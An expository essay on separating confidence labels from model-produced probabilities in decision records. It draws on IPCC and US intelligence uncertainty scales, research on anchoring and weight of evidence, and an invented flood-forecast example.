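# How confidence labels in decision records come to follow the numbers that models produce

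## What does a confidence label say that a model's number does not?

People who forecast floods, assess climate research or analyse foreign governments often write down both how probable an event is and how good their grounds are for that probability. A forecaster may write that a river will likely overflow by Friday and add that she has low confidence in this. The probability often begins as a number from a computer. A person normally adds the confidence statement after seeing that number, and can end up repeating the probability in other words.

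A *decision record* is the written account of a judgement or decision, including its evidence, its reasons and the uncertainty its author states. A *model output* is a number, such as a probability, score or range, that a statistical model, simulation or AI system produced before the reviewer began the case. A *likelihood term* is a word for a range of probabilities. On one widely used scale, "likely" means 66 to 100 percent. A *confidence label* is a verbal category, such as "low", "medium" or "high confidence", for how well a judgement is supported. Reviewers are supposed to base the label on the *evidence basis*, which is the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence behind the judgement.

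*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a model gives a 0.8 chance of flooding on a hundred separate occasions and the river floods on about eighty of them, the model is well calibrated at that level. Nobody can read this off a single forecast, since 0.8 is compatible with a flood and with a dry week. Checking it takes a history of comparable cases, and whether such a history exists is itself part of the evidence basis. (Climate assessors also speak of "calibrated language", by which they mean words with agreed definitions. That is a separate use of the term.)

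### Two coins, one probability

Suppose someone has tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,000 heads. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5. A second coin comes from a shop that sells trick coins, and nobody has tossed it. It may favour heads or tails, but there is no evidence for which, so a reasonable person again gives heads a probability of 0.5. The direction of the evidence is the same for both coins, but there is far more evidence about the first.

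The difference shows when each coin lands heads ten times in a row. A standard rule, which starts by treating every possible bias as equally plausible, puts the probability of another head after h heads in n tosses at (h + 1)/(n + 2). That gives 5,011/10,012, or 0.5005, for the tested coin and 11/12, or about 0.92, for the untested one. Both probabilities were 0.5 before these ten tosses, but new results could change the untested coin's far more.

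Confidence can be high even when the probability is not, though people often misread high confidence as high probability. An observer who has tested a coin can be very confident that the chance of heads is 0.5, and a doctor can be very confident that the chance of a side effect is 0.01.

John Maynard Keynes distinguished the "weight" of evidence, meaning how much of it there is, from the balance of evidence for or against a claim. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Belief, Weight of Evidence and Uncertainty Reporting*, illustrates the idea with two urns, each holding a hundred balls that are black or white. An observer has seen two draws from the first urn, one of them black, and a million draws from the second, half of them black. Many people would rather bet on the second urn. Under standard Bayesian decision theory, which values a bet using a single probability for each event, they have no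 reason to prefer it, because the probability of drawing black is one half for both urns.

Some Bayesians reply that ordinary probability theory already captures weight. The coin formula, for example, keeps count of the tosses. Hill answers that, in that theory, the count makes no difference to which urn a person should bet on. That seems right for a single bet on the next draw, but less clearly so when people can wait and gather more evidence, because they have a reason to wait if the probability may still change a lot.

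In Hill's proposal, a person's beliefs form a nested family of sets of probabilities, in which larger sets represent higher confidence. For the little-sampled urn, she can have low confidence that the chance of black is exactly 0.5 and the highest confidence only that it lies between 0.01 and 0.99. The stakes determine which set she uses, because a belief needs more confidence to guide a more important decision. At high stakes she might use a range of 1/4 to 3/4 for the little-sampled urn and keep 1/2 for the other. If she values each bet by the worst case in its range, and values money in proportion to its amount, a ticket that pays $100 on black is worth $25 to her for the little-sampled urn and $50 for the other. Hill offers this as an account of rational choice and does not test how people use labels. Still, it gives a practical reason to record more than the probability, since someone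 who sees only "0.5" cannot tell which of the two prices is sensible.

### A flood forecast, with and without its gauges

In an invented example, a model combines river gauge readings with a rainfall forecast and gives a 0.82 probability that the river will flood a town within two days.

In case A all the gauges work, and the model's developers have tested it on many similar storms. On past occasions when it gave about 0.8, floods followed roughly four times in five. In case B two gauges upstream have failed, the software fills the gap with estimates from their neighbours, and no similar storm is on record. The model again gives 0.82. (A better model might widen its range or pull its probability back toward the long-run average when gauges drop out. Suppose that this one does not, or that its corrected figure happens to come out at 0.82 too.)

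"Likely" covers 66 to 100 percent, so it fits both cases, but "high confidence" fits only A. The right label for B is probably "low", or at most "medium" if the remaining gauges are close to the town, and the record should give the failed gauges as the reason.

A reviewer sees 0.82 in both cases, considers it a strong number, and writes "likely, high confidence" each time. Both records are anchored, because the reviewer chose the label from the number and not from the evidence basis. The problem doesn't show in case A, where "high" happens to be correct. In case B, an emergency manager who reads "high confidence" has no particular reason to send someone upstream to read the water level by hand, or to ask for a fresh forecast once the gauges are back. And if the reviewer writes "high" whenever the model's figure is above 0.8, the manager could have worked out the label from the figure herself,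 so the label adds no information even though it looks like a second opinion.

### The climate panel's scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has separate scales for the two statements. Its uncertainty language began as probabilities from one working group and developed unevenly. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter on that history, describes how the working groups could choose among several approaches for the fourth assessment, until an outside review in 2010 recommended a common one. That review led to the four-page *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* by Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010).

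Authors first rate the evidence as "limited", "medium" or "robust" according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, then rate agreement as "low", "medium" or "high". Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good evidence point the same way. The two ratings form a grid of nine cells, which authors use to choose a confidence level on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Confidence rises as evidence becomes more robust and agreement increases, but no formula sets the level, so two teams in the same cell may choose different ones. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report only these two ratings and assign no confidence level.

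Likelihood has its own scale of seven terms, each tied to a range of probability. Authors may take the probability from statistical analysis, model results or a survey of expert views. Mastrandrea and colleagues write that "confidence should not be interpreted probabilistically", and they also distinguish it from the "statistical confidence" of a confidence interval. Authors should not use "about as likely as not", the term for 33 to 66 percent, to express a lack of knowledge. The term fits the tested coin, but for the untested one they should use the ratings of evidence and agreement instead.

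Mastrandrea and colleagues also let authors leave out the confidence level when they give a probability and their confidence in the finding is "high" or "very high". "Likely" on its own therefore implies at least high confidence. The forecaster could write just "likely" in case A, but in case B she would have to add the lower confidence level to avoid misleading readers. She might not be allowed to use "likely" at all in case B, because another part of the instructions lets authors assign a likelihood to an event only where confidence "should be" high or very high. Published findings nevertheless sometimes combine a likelihood term with a lower confidence level. Hill quotes an IPCC finding, given with "medium confidence", that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. How the two scales should fit together remains in dispute, and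 *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues throughout against a mathematical model of the relation.

The 2010 wording is still in use. IPCC authors applied it in the fifth and sixth assessments, and the IPCC's *Background material* (2026) cites it as the basis for confidence statements in the seventh assessment cycle. A steering committee wrote that document for two workshops in February 2026, and the panel has not endorsed it. The document also says that AI cannot assign confidence or likelihood ratings, because they require human judgement about evidence quality, physical mechanisms and expert knowledge that may not be in print. It cites research in which general-purpose language models tended to be overconfident. That is evidence that such models have done the job badly, but it does not show that AI cannot do it.

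### Likelihood and confidence in US intelligence

Under *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, American intelligence analysts should explain, for each major judgement, how likely the event is and how confident they are "in the basis for this judgment". The quoted phrase is close to what this field means by an evidence basis. ODNI's list of what confidence may rest on includes the quantity and quality of source material, the logic of the argument and the analyst's understanding of the topic.

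For likelihood, analysts choose from seven bands, each with two permitted names. The bands do not match the climate panel's.

| Term in Mastrandrea and colleagues | Probability | Term in ODNI | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely, probable | 55–80% |
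| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |

The climate bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely", whereas the intelligence bands are adjacent and do not overlap. The flood model's 0.82 is "likely" on the climate scale and "very likely" on the intelligence scale. A likelihood term therefore means little unless the record also identifies the scale.

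The two institutions also place the label differently. Climate authors put the confidence label in brackets after the finding. Intelligence analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, which ODNI says is to avoid confusion. They would write Case B as two sentences: "The river will very likely flood the town within two days. The forecaster has low confidence in this judgement because two gauges have failed and no similar storm is on record."

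ODNI does not define the confidence levels themselves. National Intelligence University (2024) gives the fullest account of that gap, using information up to April 2019. The study traces confidence levels back to the 1950s, when analysts used them for margins of error around estimated numbers, such as Soviet production figures. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency briefly tried using a percentage for the probability of a judgement and a letter for confidence in the source material. The 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction contained confidence levels that nobody had clearly defined. Congress responded to that estimate's failure and to the September 11 attacks with a 2004 law that made the expression of uncertainty a criterion for evaluating every agency's work.

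Most agencies settled on three levels: "low", "moderate" (or "medium") and "high". The National Intelligence Council, which writes the most formal joint assessments, defined them in a standard text box. High confidence generally means that the information is good or that the issue allows a solid judgement, though the judgement could still be wrong. Moderate confidence generally means that the information is credible and plausible, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated. The agencies applied different criteria. All of them put the quality of sources first, according to National Intelligence University research, but some also counted the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the chance of deception. Senior readers complained that they could not follow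 sentences that mixed likelihood with confidence. Those complaints led to the rule that the two must be stated in separate sentences, which appeared first as guidance in 2013 and then in the 2015 directive.

The university's paper describes statements of likelihood and confidence as distinct but related. In its example, an analyst could plausibly write that one country will "probably" invade another tomorrow and have moderate confidence in this, but it would make no sense to write that it "almost certainly" will and have low confidence. So even in principle, the label is not fully independent of the number, at least near the ends of the scale.

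The directive remains the standard. The amendments listed at the top of it concern an ombuds office and yearly training for analysts, and the Federation of American Scientists still lists it with the date January 2015. Some practitioners want to change the bands. One former analyst argues for four instead of seven in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*.

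### Anchoring

Anchoring is the pull of a judgement toward a number already seen, beyond what that number's information justifies. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in 1974. They spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 and asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. Participants then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45 percent among those who saw it stop at 65. The wheel's number contained no information about the United Nations, so the whole shift counts as anchoring. A flood model's 0.82 does contain information, and a sensible reviewer lets it move her estimate of the chance of a flood. Only movement beyond what that information justifies is anchoring. Mastrandrea and colleagues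 similarly warn climate authors about estimates that stick to earlier values "to a greater extent than is justified". Tversky and Kahneman, though, tested how one percentage affects an estimate of another. In the flood record the anchor is a probability and the judgement it may affect is a verbal rating of evidence, so their experiment alone cannot show whether anchoring affects such ratings.

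## Should the label ever follow the number?

A confidence label that always moves with the model's number is a mistake only if the two should measure different things. The IPCC's instructions allow two readings. On a *substitutional* reading, confidence and likelihood measure the same uncertainty, and authors use a confidence label where they have no number. On a *non-substitutional* reading, authors report a result with the likelihood term and judge that result with the confidence label.

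The flood forecaster's model gives 0.82 both when all the gauges work and when two have failed, so she writes "likely" in both cases under either reading. Under the substitutional reading, she needs no confidence label. She would use one only if the model crashed and she had to judge from experience, and "high confidence that the river will flood" would then mean roughly "likely". If she adds a label to the 0.82 anyway, it should agree with the number, because both express the same thing. Under the non-substitutional reading, she adds "high confidence" when all the gauges work and "low confidence" when two have failed. Writing "likely, high confidence" when two gauges have failed is therefore harmless repetition under the substitutional reading but an error under the non-substitutional one.

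Published climate findings give some support both to treating confidence as a substitute for likelihood and to treating the two as separate measures. *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Harris's 2021 doctoral thesis on the IPCC framework, quotes an instruction to assign a likelihood to a range "when possible; otherwise only assign confidence". IPCC authors did this in 2013 when they estimated that thawing permafrost would release 50 to 250 billion tonnes of carbon this century under a high-emissions scenario. They gave the range "low confidence" and no likelihood, so confidence appears to have been a substitute. But the same assessment attaches both terms to some single findings, which would be redundant if they measured the same thing. Harris traces part of the confusion to the fourth assessment, when the panel adopted two scales for two reasons that were in tension.

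The better reading is that a confidence label should report something separate from the number, at least when the record already contains one. In its first three assessments, and again in 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave the same range, 1.5 to 4.5°C, for how far a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet. Research on this warming grew a great deal over those years. The range alone didn't show that growth, but a separate label could have.

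Wüthrich (2016), in *Conceptualizing uncertainty*, argues that the framework has three conceptual problems even when interpreted charitably, and that these point to untenable assumptions about how evidence is combined. Harris takes from him one difficulty with the grid of evidence and agreement. If scientists base their views on the evidence, it is odd for evidence to be robust while agreement is low. Harris concludes that agreement should count only as part of the assessment of the evidence. The same caution applies to the flood record, because a reviewer who took her opinion from the model does not count as a second source supporting it.

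### Confidence as resilience

The philosopher Eric Winsberg proposed a more exact meaning for the label. In a passage that Harris quotes, he compares high confidence in a probability to a strong belief that the probability will be "resilient in the face of future evidence". Authors would judge this resilience by how varied the supporting evidence is and how well its sources agree. The 0.5 assigned to an untested coin is an obvious example of a probability that lacks resilience.

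For a flood forecast, resilience has to mean resilience against a particular kind of evidence, because once the two days have passed the probability will be close to 0 or 1 whatever the forecaster knew at the start. If all the gauges are working, most of the remaining doubt is about rain that has not yet fallen, which nobody can look up. But if two gauges are down, somebody could drive upstream and read the water level. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 70 percent chance that this reading would raise the probability to 0.97 and a 30 percent chance that it would lower it to 0.47. The average is 0.7 × 0.97 + 0.3 × 0.47 = 0.82. Her best figure today is therefore the same as it would be with working gauges, although one reading could take it below one half. The emergency manager can see from a low label that it is worth calling someone to have the level read.

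Harris raises two objections to Winsberg. The first is that climate authors often state a confidence level without any likelihood, which leaves no probability whose resilience the label could describe. This is a problem for the IPCC but not for the flood record, which always has a number. Harris also doubts that anyone can assess resilience, and notes that the usual examples all involve an unknown chance, such as a coin's bias. This second objection partly applies here too, since the forecaster's 70 and 30 percent are guesses. But she has a definite measurement in mind, while a climate author asked to imagine the next decade of research does not.

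Jones, a lead author on three IPCC assessments, took likelihood to describe the world and confidence to describe what authors know about it. On Harris's reconstruction, authors use "likely" to state an objective chance and "high confidence" to state how sure they are of it. But the probabilities in climate reports are mostly not objective chances. Even if they were, Harris argues, authors would have no reason to withhold them when confidence is only medium. Someone with medium confidence that a coin strongly favours heads should report exactly that. If she reports only "medium confidence in heads", she leaves out the bias she found. Harris ends by doubting that any reading fits the panel's rule that authors should give a likelihood only when confidence is high. This is a stronger argument against the rule than against having two scales, and it suggests that reviewers should attach the confidence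 label to the probability, never to the event alone.

### Is confidence just another probability?

The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn object that confidence in a claim is just a subjective probability. If so, a second scale measures nothing more, and a label that agrees with the number is merely consistent with it.

They are right about a sentence such as "I am confident that the river will flood". The usual reply is that the label concerns a different claim, namely that the probability of a flood is about 0.82. A defender of the objection can answer that this claim has a probability of its own. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, work out what happens then. Suppose a person considers several probability distributions p₁, p₂ and so on, and gives each a weight aᵢ for how much she trusts it, with weights that sum to 1. The value of an action f is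 then

V(f) = Σ aᵢ · EUᵢ(f),

where EUᵢ(f) is the action's expected benefit under distribution pᵢ. This sum equals the expected benefit under one averaged distribution, so the second layer of probabilities disappears from the decision. In their example, a group of coin experts agrees that the chance of heads is one half, while in another version half the group says 0 and half says 1. The average is one half both times, and the formula values a bet on heads identically. Bradley and colleagues find it reasonable to have more confidence in the first situation and to let this affect important choices.

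Some will disagree, citing the philosopher John Broome, who advises people without firm probabilities to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values". In his view, nothing would be lost if the second layer disappeared. But the dispute is about how to bet. A record also has to help people decide whether to gather more evidence, and the averaged number is not enough for that.

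A second reply is that reviewers may not be able to supply the numbers needed to multiply and add weights. The climate panel's labels give only an order, from "very low" to "very high", and Bradley and colleagues ask why somebody who struggles to give a precise probability would find it easier to give a precise weight for her trust in it. Harris notes that Aven himself later wrote of the "strength of the knowledge" behind a subjective probability, and a label could still report that strength.

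For Hill, the odds a person accepts show her degree of belief, and the amount she will stake at those odds shows her confidence in it. Suppose she knows that at least 10 of an urn's 100 balls are black and has seen one black ball in two draws. She might pay only $1 million for a ticket that returns $10 million on black, yet pay far more than 10 cents for one that returns $1. Under ordinary expected value, with money valued in proportion to its amount, she should pay the same fraction of the return both times. Hill thinks it is reasonable that she doesn't, because a large bet should rest on beliefs she holds with more confidence.

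Hill also separates confidence from caution. Two people can hold the same beliefs with the same confidence and still act differently, because one is more willing to rely on weakly supported beliefs when much is at stake. Whoever makes the decision should choose how cautious to be, so the flood forecaster shouldn't lower her label because a flood would be disastrous or raise it because an evacuation would be expensive.

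With any scale of words, two reviewers may still mean different things by "high". Hill proposes an urn as a common reference. It holds 20 balls, each red or blue, and an observer has seen an even number of draws, half of them red. The claim to be judged is that the chance of drawing red is at least 0.4. Ten draws give this claim some support, and a hundred give it much more. Each reviewer could say how many draws would make her as confident in the claim as she is in the flood probability. The comparison may seem artificial to people who don't work with urns, but it shows that reviewers can compare their confidence without turning it into a probability of flooding.

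### Larger sets, higher confidence

Bradley and colleagues turn Hill's nested sets into a procedure that climate authors could use. Experts sort every possible probability distribution for a quantity into tiers by plausibility. The most plausible tier forms the smallest set, and each larger set adds the next tier. The experts are surer that a larger set contains the right distribution, so it gets a higher confidence level. To report an event's probability at a given confidence level, they take the corresponding set and give the range from the lowest to the highest probability that its distributions assign to the event.

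For rain tomorrow, the smallest set of probabilities might run from 0.4 to 0.6, the next from 0.3 to 0.7 and a third from 0.1 to 0.9. An expert can give all three ranges at once, with more confidence in each wider one.

Their main example is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The 2013 assessment found it "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5°C and "extremely unlikely" below 1°C, both with high confidence. It found values above 6°C "very unlikely", with medium confidence. Bradley and colleagues construct an illustrative collection of distributions that would produce these findings. The medium-confidence set contains two distributions, one that gives values above 6°C a probability near 0 and one that gives them just under 0.1. "Very unlikely" means a probability from 0 to 0.1 on the panel's scale, so the record reads "very unlikely (medium confidence)". The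 high-confidence set adds three more distributions, and the one with the fattest upper tail gives values above 6°C a probability of 0.2.

| Climate sensitivity | Probability at medium confidence | Probability at high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Above 6°C | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Below 1°C | 0 to 0.01 | 0 to 0.05 |

The evidence is the same in both columns. Experts who want to claim higher confidence have to accept a wider range, which for values above 6°C means moving from "less than 10 percent" to "less than 20 percent". In this proposal, the label can therefore properly depend on the width of the range, but not on how high the probability is. The proposal doesn't support a reviewer who writes "high confidence" because 0.82 looks like a strong figure.

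In the flood example, a forecaster with all her gauges might put the probability between 0.75 and 0.88 at high confidence, which counts as "likely". With two gauges down, she might accept that range only at low confidence. She might need 0.55 to 0.93 for medium confidence and 0.3 to 0.98 for high confidence. (These figures are invented.) She could then write "likely" with low confidence or "more likely than not" with medium confidence, and both would honestly report the same state of knowledge. Bradley and colleagues recommend reporting at more than one level where the evidence allows, and say they found no IPCC finding that does so for a single range of values. They add that authors who choose one level may appear to tell readers how cautious to be.

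The published findings do not determine the sets of distributions, because many other sets would yield the same three statements about climate sensitivity. Nor do they show how wide the ranges would be at very high confidence. The proposal also limits how likelihoods can be combined. If low rainfall is likely and low temperature is likely, each with high confidence, then there is high confidence that each is likely, but it does not follow that both will probably occur together.

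*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the panel could not apply the proposal coherently because it has no suitable distributions to sort. If the distributions described objective chances, confidence could be the authors' degree of belief that a set contains the true one. But distributions for climate sensitivity mostly express incomplete knowledge of a fixed quantity. The distributions could instead express the authors' own beliefs given all the evidence, but hardly any of these exist. One of the first attempts to combine the lines of evidence on climate sensitivity into a single distribution appeared only in 2020. Even if many existed, nobody has principled criteria for ranking distributions that start from different assumptions. Sorting the distributions published in separate studies would not help, since most use only part of the evidence and none is anyone's overall estimate.

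The ranking problem is serious, and it applies to the flood too. An engineer could rerun the model with different guesses for the missing gauges, but deciding which runs are plausible enough for the medium-confidence set would still be a judgement. The paper's further criticism is less damaging. Bradley and Hill both connect confidence with the weight of evidence, but the paper points out that beliefs which take in all the evidence must rest on the same evidence, so every set of them should have equal weight. That is true of the amount of evidence, but the same evidence can support a vague claim better than a precise one. Two draws from an urn, for example, support "between 0.01 and 0.99" better than "exactly one half". Comparing two cases at the same confidence level shows the effect of having more evidence. The high-confidence range is narrow with working gauges and wide without them.

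The panel still mixes the scales, but more pragmatically. Its latest assessment put climate sensitivity "very likely" between 2 and 5°C, with only medium confidence in the upper end.

### Correcting the number or lowering the label

*Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) shows that the climate panel's probabilities come from statistical methods whose results mean different things. A classical 90 percent interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 90 percent of repeated uses. A Bayesian 90 percent interval contains 90 percent of the probability after an analyst has combined starting assumptions with data. Estimates of human-caused warming by 2010–2019 were 0.89 to 1.17°C in a Bayesian study, 0.92 to 1.30°C in a classical study and 0.94 to 1.22°C in a third study. The IPCC took the narrowest range, to one decimal place, that covered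 all three and called that range, 0.8 to 1.3°C, "likely".

Dethier calls that "likely" a "thin" score for how compatible the evidence is with a claim, according to the best method available. It is neither a long-run frequency nor anyone's degree of belief. The confidence label then expresses how reliable the authors judge the method to be. This is close to the non-substitutional reading, and it comes with a warning against using such a likelihood in a decision calculation without first examining how the authors obtained it.

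Dethier also offers a rule for handling a known weakness in a method. If authors are reasonably sure that fixing the weakness would reduce support for the claim, they should lower the likelihood. If they cannot tell what the fix would do, they should leave the likelihood alone and express the doubt in the confidence label. For warming from greenhouse gases between 1951 and 2010, two studies together gave a 90 percent range of 0.5 to 1.3°C, which would be "very likely" on the IPCC's scale. The IPCC authors reported it as "likely" to allow for remaining uncertainty. Dethier presents the rule as a principle and concedes that IPCC authors do not follow it consistently.

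The rule works well for the broken gauges. If engineers know that the software's substitute readings run high when the ground is saturated, the forecaster should lower the 0.82. If nobody knows which way they err, she should keep 0.82 and write "low confidence". Doing both for the same fault would count it twice. A corrected number may deserve a better label than the raw one, so she needs to know which doubts the number already accounts for before she chooses the label. Harris complains that climate reports seldom make this clear. For instance, calling a 90 percent range "likely" can shift up to 24 percentage points of probability outside the range, and the panel's guidance doesn't specify how large such a shift should be.

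### What a calibrated number can reveal

There is still a respectable argument for letting the label follow the number. A well-calibrated model can reach a probability far from the usual rate of flooding only if its inputs are informative, and informative inputs are a good evidence basis. On this argument, a figure such as 0.95 indicates that the evidence is good, and a reviewer who responds with "high confidence" has understood it correctly.

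Extreme probabilities from a calibrated model do imply informative inputs. If the river floods after one storm in ten, a calibrated model with useless inputs has to give 0.1 every time. The odds of a flood are its probability divided by the probability of no flood, which here is 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9. Seeing the inputs multiplies these odds by how many times as likely such inputs are before a flood as before a dry outcome. A forecast of 0.82 means odds of about 4.6 to 1, so the inputs must be about 41 times as likely before a flood. For 0.95 the factor is 171. A calibrated model cannot regularly produce such figures from poor data. This may be why it sounds absurd for an intelligence analyst to write that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen and add that she has low confidence.

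However, how much the evidence must change the odds to reach 0.82 depends on the usual rate. In a town that floods after four storms in five, the odds start at 4 to 1, and the evidence needs to multiply them by only about 1.14. The 0.82 then reflects almost no information about this particular storm. A reviewer who sees 0.82 without the usual rate cannot tell the two situations apart.

The step from informative inputs to a good evidence basis is weaker. An evidence basis includes the quality and consistency of the evidence as well as how strongly it points one way. A single upstream gauge may separate floods from dry outcomes very well and still have nothing to check it against. The reverse inference fails, since the coin tossed 10,000 times has a probability of 0.5 and an excellent evidence basis. So the argument can at most justify a higher label for a number far from the usual rate, not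 a lower label for a number in the middle.

Calibration is the premise most likely to fail in practice. A good overall record can hide a bad one in a subgroup. For example, suppose a model gave 1,000 past forecasts of 0.82, and floods followed 820 of them. The model is perfectly calibrated at 0.82 overall. But if gauges had failed in 20 of those cases and floods followed only 8 of the 20, the flood rate with broken gauges was 0.4. A forecaster with two gauges down needs the record for those 20 cases, but in the flood example there is no record of any similar storm.

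Outside the tested conditions, a more extreme output can even call for a lower confidence label. Suppose a simple model takes the upstream water level x, in metres, and computes the probability of a flood as 1/(1 + e^(5 − x)). Its developers fitted it to storms with levels between 3 and 6 metres, where it gives probabilities from 0.12 to 0.73. In an exceptional storm the level reaches 9 metres and the model gives 0.98. No past storm supports that figure, which is high only because the formula approaches 1 as x grows. The town may well flood, but perhaps the river spills across farmland at 7 metres and much of the water never reaches the town. As levels rise beyond 6 metres, the model's output becomes more extreme while the relevant evidence runs out, so a label that follows the output will rise when it should fall.

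*Justified agreement* is a match between label and number that occurs because both are based on the same good evidence. For the flood record, it requires a history of comparable forecasts, working inputs within the range the developers tested, and a number far enough from the usual rate to be informative. The reviewer must also have checked these things using the model's test results and the state of the gauges, since the 0.82 alone doesn't show them. If she writes "high confidence" for those reasons when every gauge works, she will write "low" when two have failed, even though the model still gives 0.82.

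## How can anchoring be told from justified agreement?

Suppose an auditor finds "high confidence" in a flood agency's archive far more often beside large model outputs than beside small ones. This correlation alone is weak evidence of anchoring, because justified agreement would also produce it. The same clear gauge readings can support both a large output and a high confidence label.

Two competent judges often agree even when they share no evidence. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) points out that agreement between independent judges rises linearly with the adviser's accuracy. If a forecaster answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p and an independent model does so with probability q, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). A forecaster who is right 80 percent of the time will agree 56 percent of the time with a model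 that is 60 percent accurate and 74 percent of the time with one that is 90 percent accurate, although neither model has influenced her.

Shared evidence can raise agreement further. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists for the probability that a patient had a given chest condition, sometimes showing them an AI system's probability. The radiologists and the AI worked from the same X-rays. Among patients with the same diagnosis from a panel of five specialists, radiologists reported higher probabilities for those to whom the AI gave higher probabilities, even when they could not see the AI's figure. An auditor with only the two sets of numbers might have mistaken this agreement for anchoring.

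### The anchoring index

One remedy is to give people different numbers and the same question. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, turned this into a standard measure:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. For Tversky and Kahneman's wheel, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

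*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs classic experiments for AI agents, describes the 1995 design. Fifty-three Berkeley students estimated 15 uncertain quantities without an anchor. The researchers used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors. Another 103 students judged whether each quantity was above or below its anchor, then gave their own estimate. Anchors set by percentile are about equally extreme for every question, so results for different quantities can be averaged, and the average was 0.49.

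The index measures how far a number moved people, but not how far it should have. Yasseri and Reher (2019), in *Fooling with facts*, ran a version on a mobile game whose players predict real events. Players who unlocked an extra hint received, at random, either a high or a low figure, and in most questions both figures were true. For a flight from Toronto to Paris, some players learned that the longest flight in a ten-day period had taken 6 hours 51 minutes, and others that the shortest had taken 6 hours 23. The mean index came to 0.61, higher than in 1995. Yasseri and Reher suggest that the relevance of the hints is part of the reason, and they acknowledge that uninformative numbers give the strongest proof of anchoring. Some of the 0.61 may be sensible use of information. (The flight took 7 hours 4 minutes, so in this case a pull toward the higher figure did no harm.)

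In some questions, Yasseri and Reher replaced the fact with an invented prediction from a member of the game's staff, and these predictions shifted players' answers more than the facts did. A model's output is more like such a prediction than like a number from a wheel of fortune. But players who believed the prediction came from somebody knowledgeable had a reason to follow it, so the larger shift is not necessarily a larger mistake.

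For the flood model, an experimenter could give two groups of forecasters the same file, except that the model's output would be 0.65 for one group and 0.88 for the other. If the groups' median probabilities were 0.70 and 0.82, the index would be 0.12/0.23, or 0.52. Whether that is too much depends on how good the model is compared with the forecasters.

### Weight on the model

If the forecaster writes down her own estimate before she sees the model's, an analyst can fit this equation across many cases:

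final estimate = a + b₁ × first judgement + b₂ × model output

The constant a captures any general tendency for final estimates to be high or low. The coefficient b₂ is the *weight on the model*, which is how far the final estimate moves per unit change in the model output when the first judgement stays the same. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) fit such an equation to pathologists' estimates.

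*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains that the first judgement matters because a forecaster whose final estimate is near the model's may have moved towards it or may have started close to it. If the model gives 0.82 and she ends at 0.80, she may have started at 0.50 or at 0.79. A common measure for single cases, the *weight of advice*, divides the distance she moved by the distance she could have moved, (final − first)/(output − first). It is 0.94 if she started at 0.50 and 0.33 if she started at 0.79. The ratio is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the output. A forecaster who moves from 0.81 to 0.80 scores −1, as though she had strongly rejected the model, and one who starts at exactly 0.82 gets no score at all. The regression avoids dividing by these small gaps.

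A large b₂ need not be an error. Suppose forecaster and model both estimate the river's peak level in decimetres (tenths of a metre), and that both are right on average, with errors unrelated to each other. Her errors have variance R and the model's have variance M. If she puts weight w on the model and 1 − w on her own estimate, the variance of the combined error is

w²M + (1 − w)²R.

This is smallest when wM = (1 − w)R, which gives

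w = R/(R + M).

The best weight on the model is therefore the reviewer's error variance divided by the sum of the reviewer's and the model's error variances. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) derives the same rule for any number of advisers, each weighted in inverse proportion to their error variance.

With R = 16 and M = 4, the best weight on the model is 16/20, or 0.8. If the forecaster's first estimate is 60 decimetres and the model gives 50, she should end at 52. This shift is justified, even though an observer might suspect her of copying, because the combined forecast has an error variance of 3.2, compared with 4 for the model alone and 5 for an equal average of the two. Here a b₂ of 0.95 would suggest too much reliance on the model, and one of 0.5 too little.

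The formula fails when the errors are related, as they usually are if both estimates come from the same gauges. If c is the covariance of the errors (how much they vary together), the best weight on the model's figure is (R − c)/(R + M − 2c). With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, c = 4 and the best weight is 12/12, or 1. She should then adopt the model's figure, because averaging in her own estimate can't reduce the error. If she wrongly assumes independence, she keeps the weight at 0.8 and believes her error variance is 3.2, when it is really 4.48. She has moved too little toward the model and is too confident in the result. An auditor who looks only for excessive movement would miss this mistake, even though it is the kind that leads to an undeserved "high confidence" label.

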